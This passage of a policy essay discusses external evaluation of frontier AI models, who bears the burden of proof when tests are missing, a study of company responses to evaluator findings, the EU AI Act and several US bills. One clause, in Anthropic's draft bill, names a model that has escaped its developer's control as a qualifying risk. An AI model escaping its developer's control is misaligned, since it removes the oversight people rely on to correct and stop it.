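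Delay becomes more serious when one agency has to examine every product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to check models before release. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release of a leading model. Without them, it would have to either approve models it had barely examined or delay sound ones. The institute suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

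Blocking deployment over gaps in coverage might also let an evaluator stop a release without finding anything wrong, by refusing to finish a test or repeatedly asking for more access. Separating the evaluator's verdict from the deployment decision helps, because the retailer can overrule an unreasonable evaluator. Evaluators should also have to state which claim each request relates to, what result would satisfy them and how long the work would take. A developer could then ask a second evaluator to fill the gap, provided the retailer sees both reports.

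When outside evaluation is voluntary, a developer does best by never hiring an evaluator if a partial evaluation can block a release but having no evaluation cannot. The retailer avoids this by treating an agent that nobody has evaluated as one with ten gaps. A government can do the same only if the law requires evaluation.

### How companies have responded to outside findings

A verdict has little effect if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to outside evaluations of the most capable models. Casper, Singh and two co-authors identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026.

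Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The team classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response documented by the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

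Companies may have fixed some of the problems in the other 86 per cent of findings without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Treating every undocumented response as inaction would repeat the mistake of recording a crashed test as a failure. If the 25 documented responses were genuine, companies could have acted on anywhere from 14 to 100 per cent of the significant findings. Outsiders usually can't tell a repaired flaw from a neglected one, which is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

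Governments' responses were also limited. The team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case. It recommends formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

All of these findings describe problems that evaluators saw. A gap gives a company less reason to act, because it may not hide a problem. Companies seem unlikely to deal with gaps more reliably than with known hazards unless someone has decided beforehand what a gap will lead to.

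### Who has to prove what

When evidence is missing, the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a flaw between 0.5 and 6 per cent, and the legal limit is 2 per cent. The developer cannot release the product if it must show that the chance is below the limit, but it can if the government must show that the chance is above it.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. A developer that has to prove its product safe has a reason to run the missing test, but if the government has to prove the product dangerous, the developer may be better off skipping the test or keeping evaluators out. US securities regulation puts the burden on the company, which cannot file accounts if its auditor disclaims an opinion on them.

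A good argument for making the government prove its case is that officials might otherwise block a product for political reasons, or demand proof of safety that no developer could supply. But the law can assign the burden of producing evidence to one party and the burden of persuading the decision-maker to another. It could require a developer to supply test results and access by a fixed date, so that the developer gains nothing by withholding evidence, and then require the regulator to justify any restriction.

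### The EU's powers and the American proposals

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. If a developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk, the Commission can require measures to reduce it. Where necessary, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

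The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation without first proving that the model is dangerous. This addresses gaps where the developer has a flaw to hide, but it helps less with tests that nobody thought to request.

The United States had no comparable federal law as of early December 2026, although some developers submitted models to the government before release under a voluntary review set up under Executive Order 14409. In August, five Democratic senators criticized the review's standards as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Without published standards, a developer cannot know which missing tests might delay its model's release.

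*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under discussion by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would have overridden state AI laws.

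The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden on developers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval, based on work by independent verification organisations, before they can release an advanced model. A regulator could presumably withhold approval until it received a missing result. How often it did so would depend on the approval standard and the number of available evaluators.

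The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said developers should be able to show they had "done their homework" before their models are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

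Evaluators who work inside the company can gather evidence themselves, so the burden of proof matters less. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they would count more of the possible loss as their own. The government would get its emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

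The FRONTIER Act would rely more on transparency and verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes the version introduced in July, which she has since revised. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

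An untested component would rarely be enough for such an order. But the July version would require the largest developers to give a licensed verification organisation access to unredacted material at any time, and violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would after 150 days owe 3 per cent of its revenue, which is the EU's maximum.

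The July version also uses a form of the benefit-and-loss model. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as mitigation that ensures an AI model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The verification organisation would judge whether a developer had met this standard, so it would need to weigh benefits as well as evidence. That partly undoes the separation between the evaluator's verdict and the decision to deploy.

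Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make a model hardest to block. The Commerce Department would have to prove to a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to prove that the risk came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

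Hashim adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the simple model's terms, the court must consider the lost *B*, but the draft leaves it to the department to argue *pL*.

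Anthropic has said it will rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as also saying that the draft omits some of what the company wants in law. Hashim attributes the demanding conditions to Anthropic's fear of an unpredictable executive branch that had already targeted it. Court review is a reasonable protection against that danger, but it need not require the government to prove imminent catastrophe when the developer holds most of the evidence.

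| Law or proposal | Who has to act or prove something | Likely effect of a missing test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission must justify restrictions, and developers must give access | The Commission can evaluate the model, and can fine a developer that refuses access |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval before release | Approval may have to wait |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models must meet government standards, and government evaluators test them | Evaluators can try to run the test themselves |
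| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary must justify an emergency order | No block by itself, but penalties for refusing required access |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must prove imminent catastrophic risk in court | Almost certainly no block |

The leading developers may hire external safety auditors before Congress settles any of this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given them until 31 December 2026 to do so.

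These rules concern the most capable models and would seldom apply to a company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model. The retailer can instead use its contract to put the burden of proof on the developer. The contract could require the developer to give access to the monitoring and supply test results for the memory by a fixed date, and let the retailer refuse either component, or the whole agent, if the developer does not do so.
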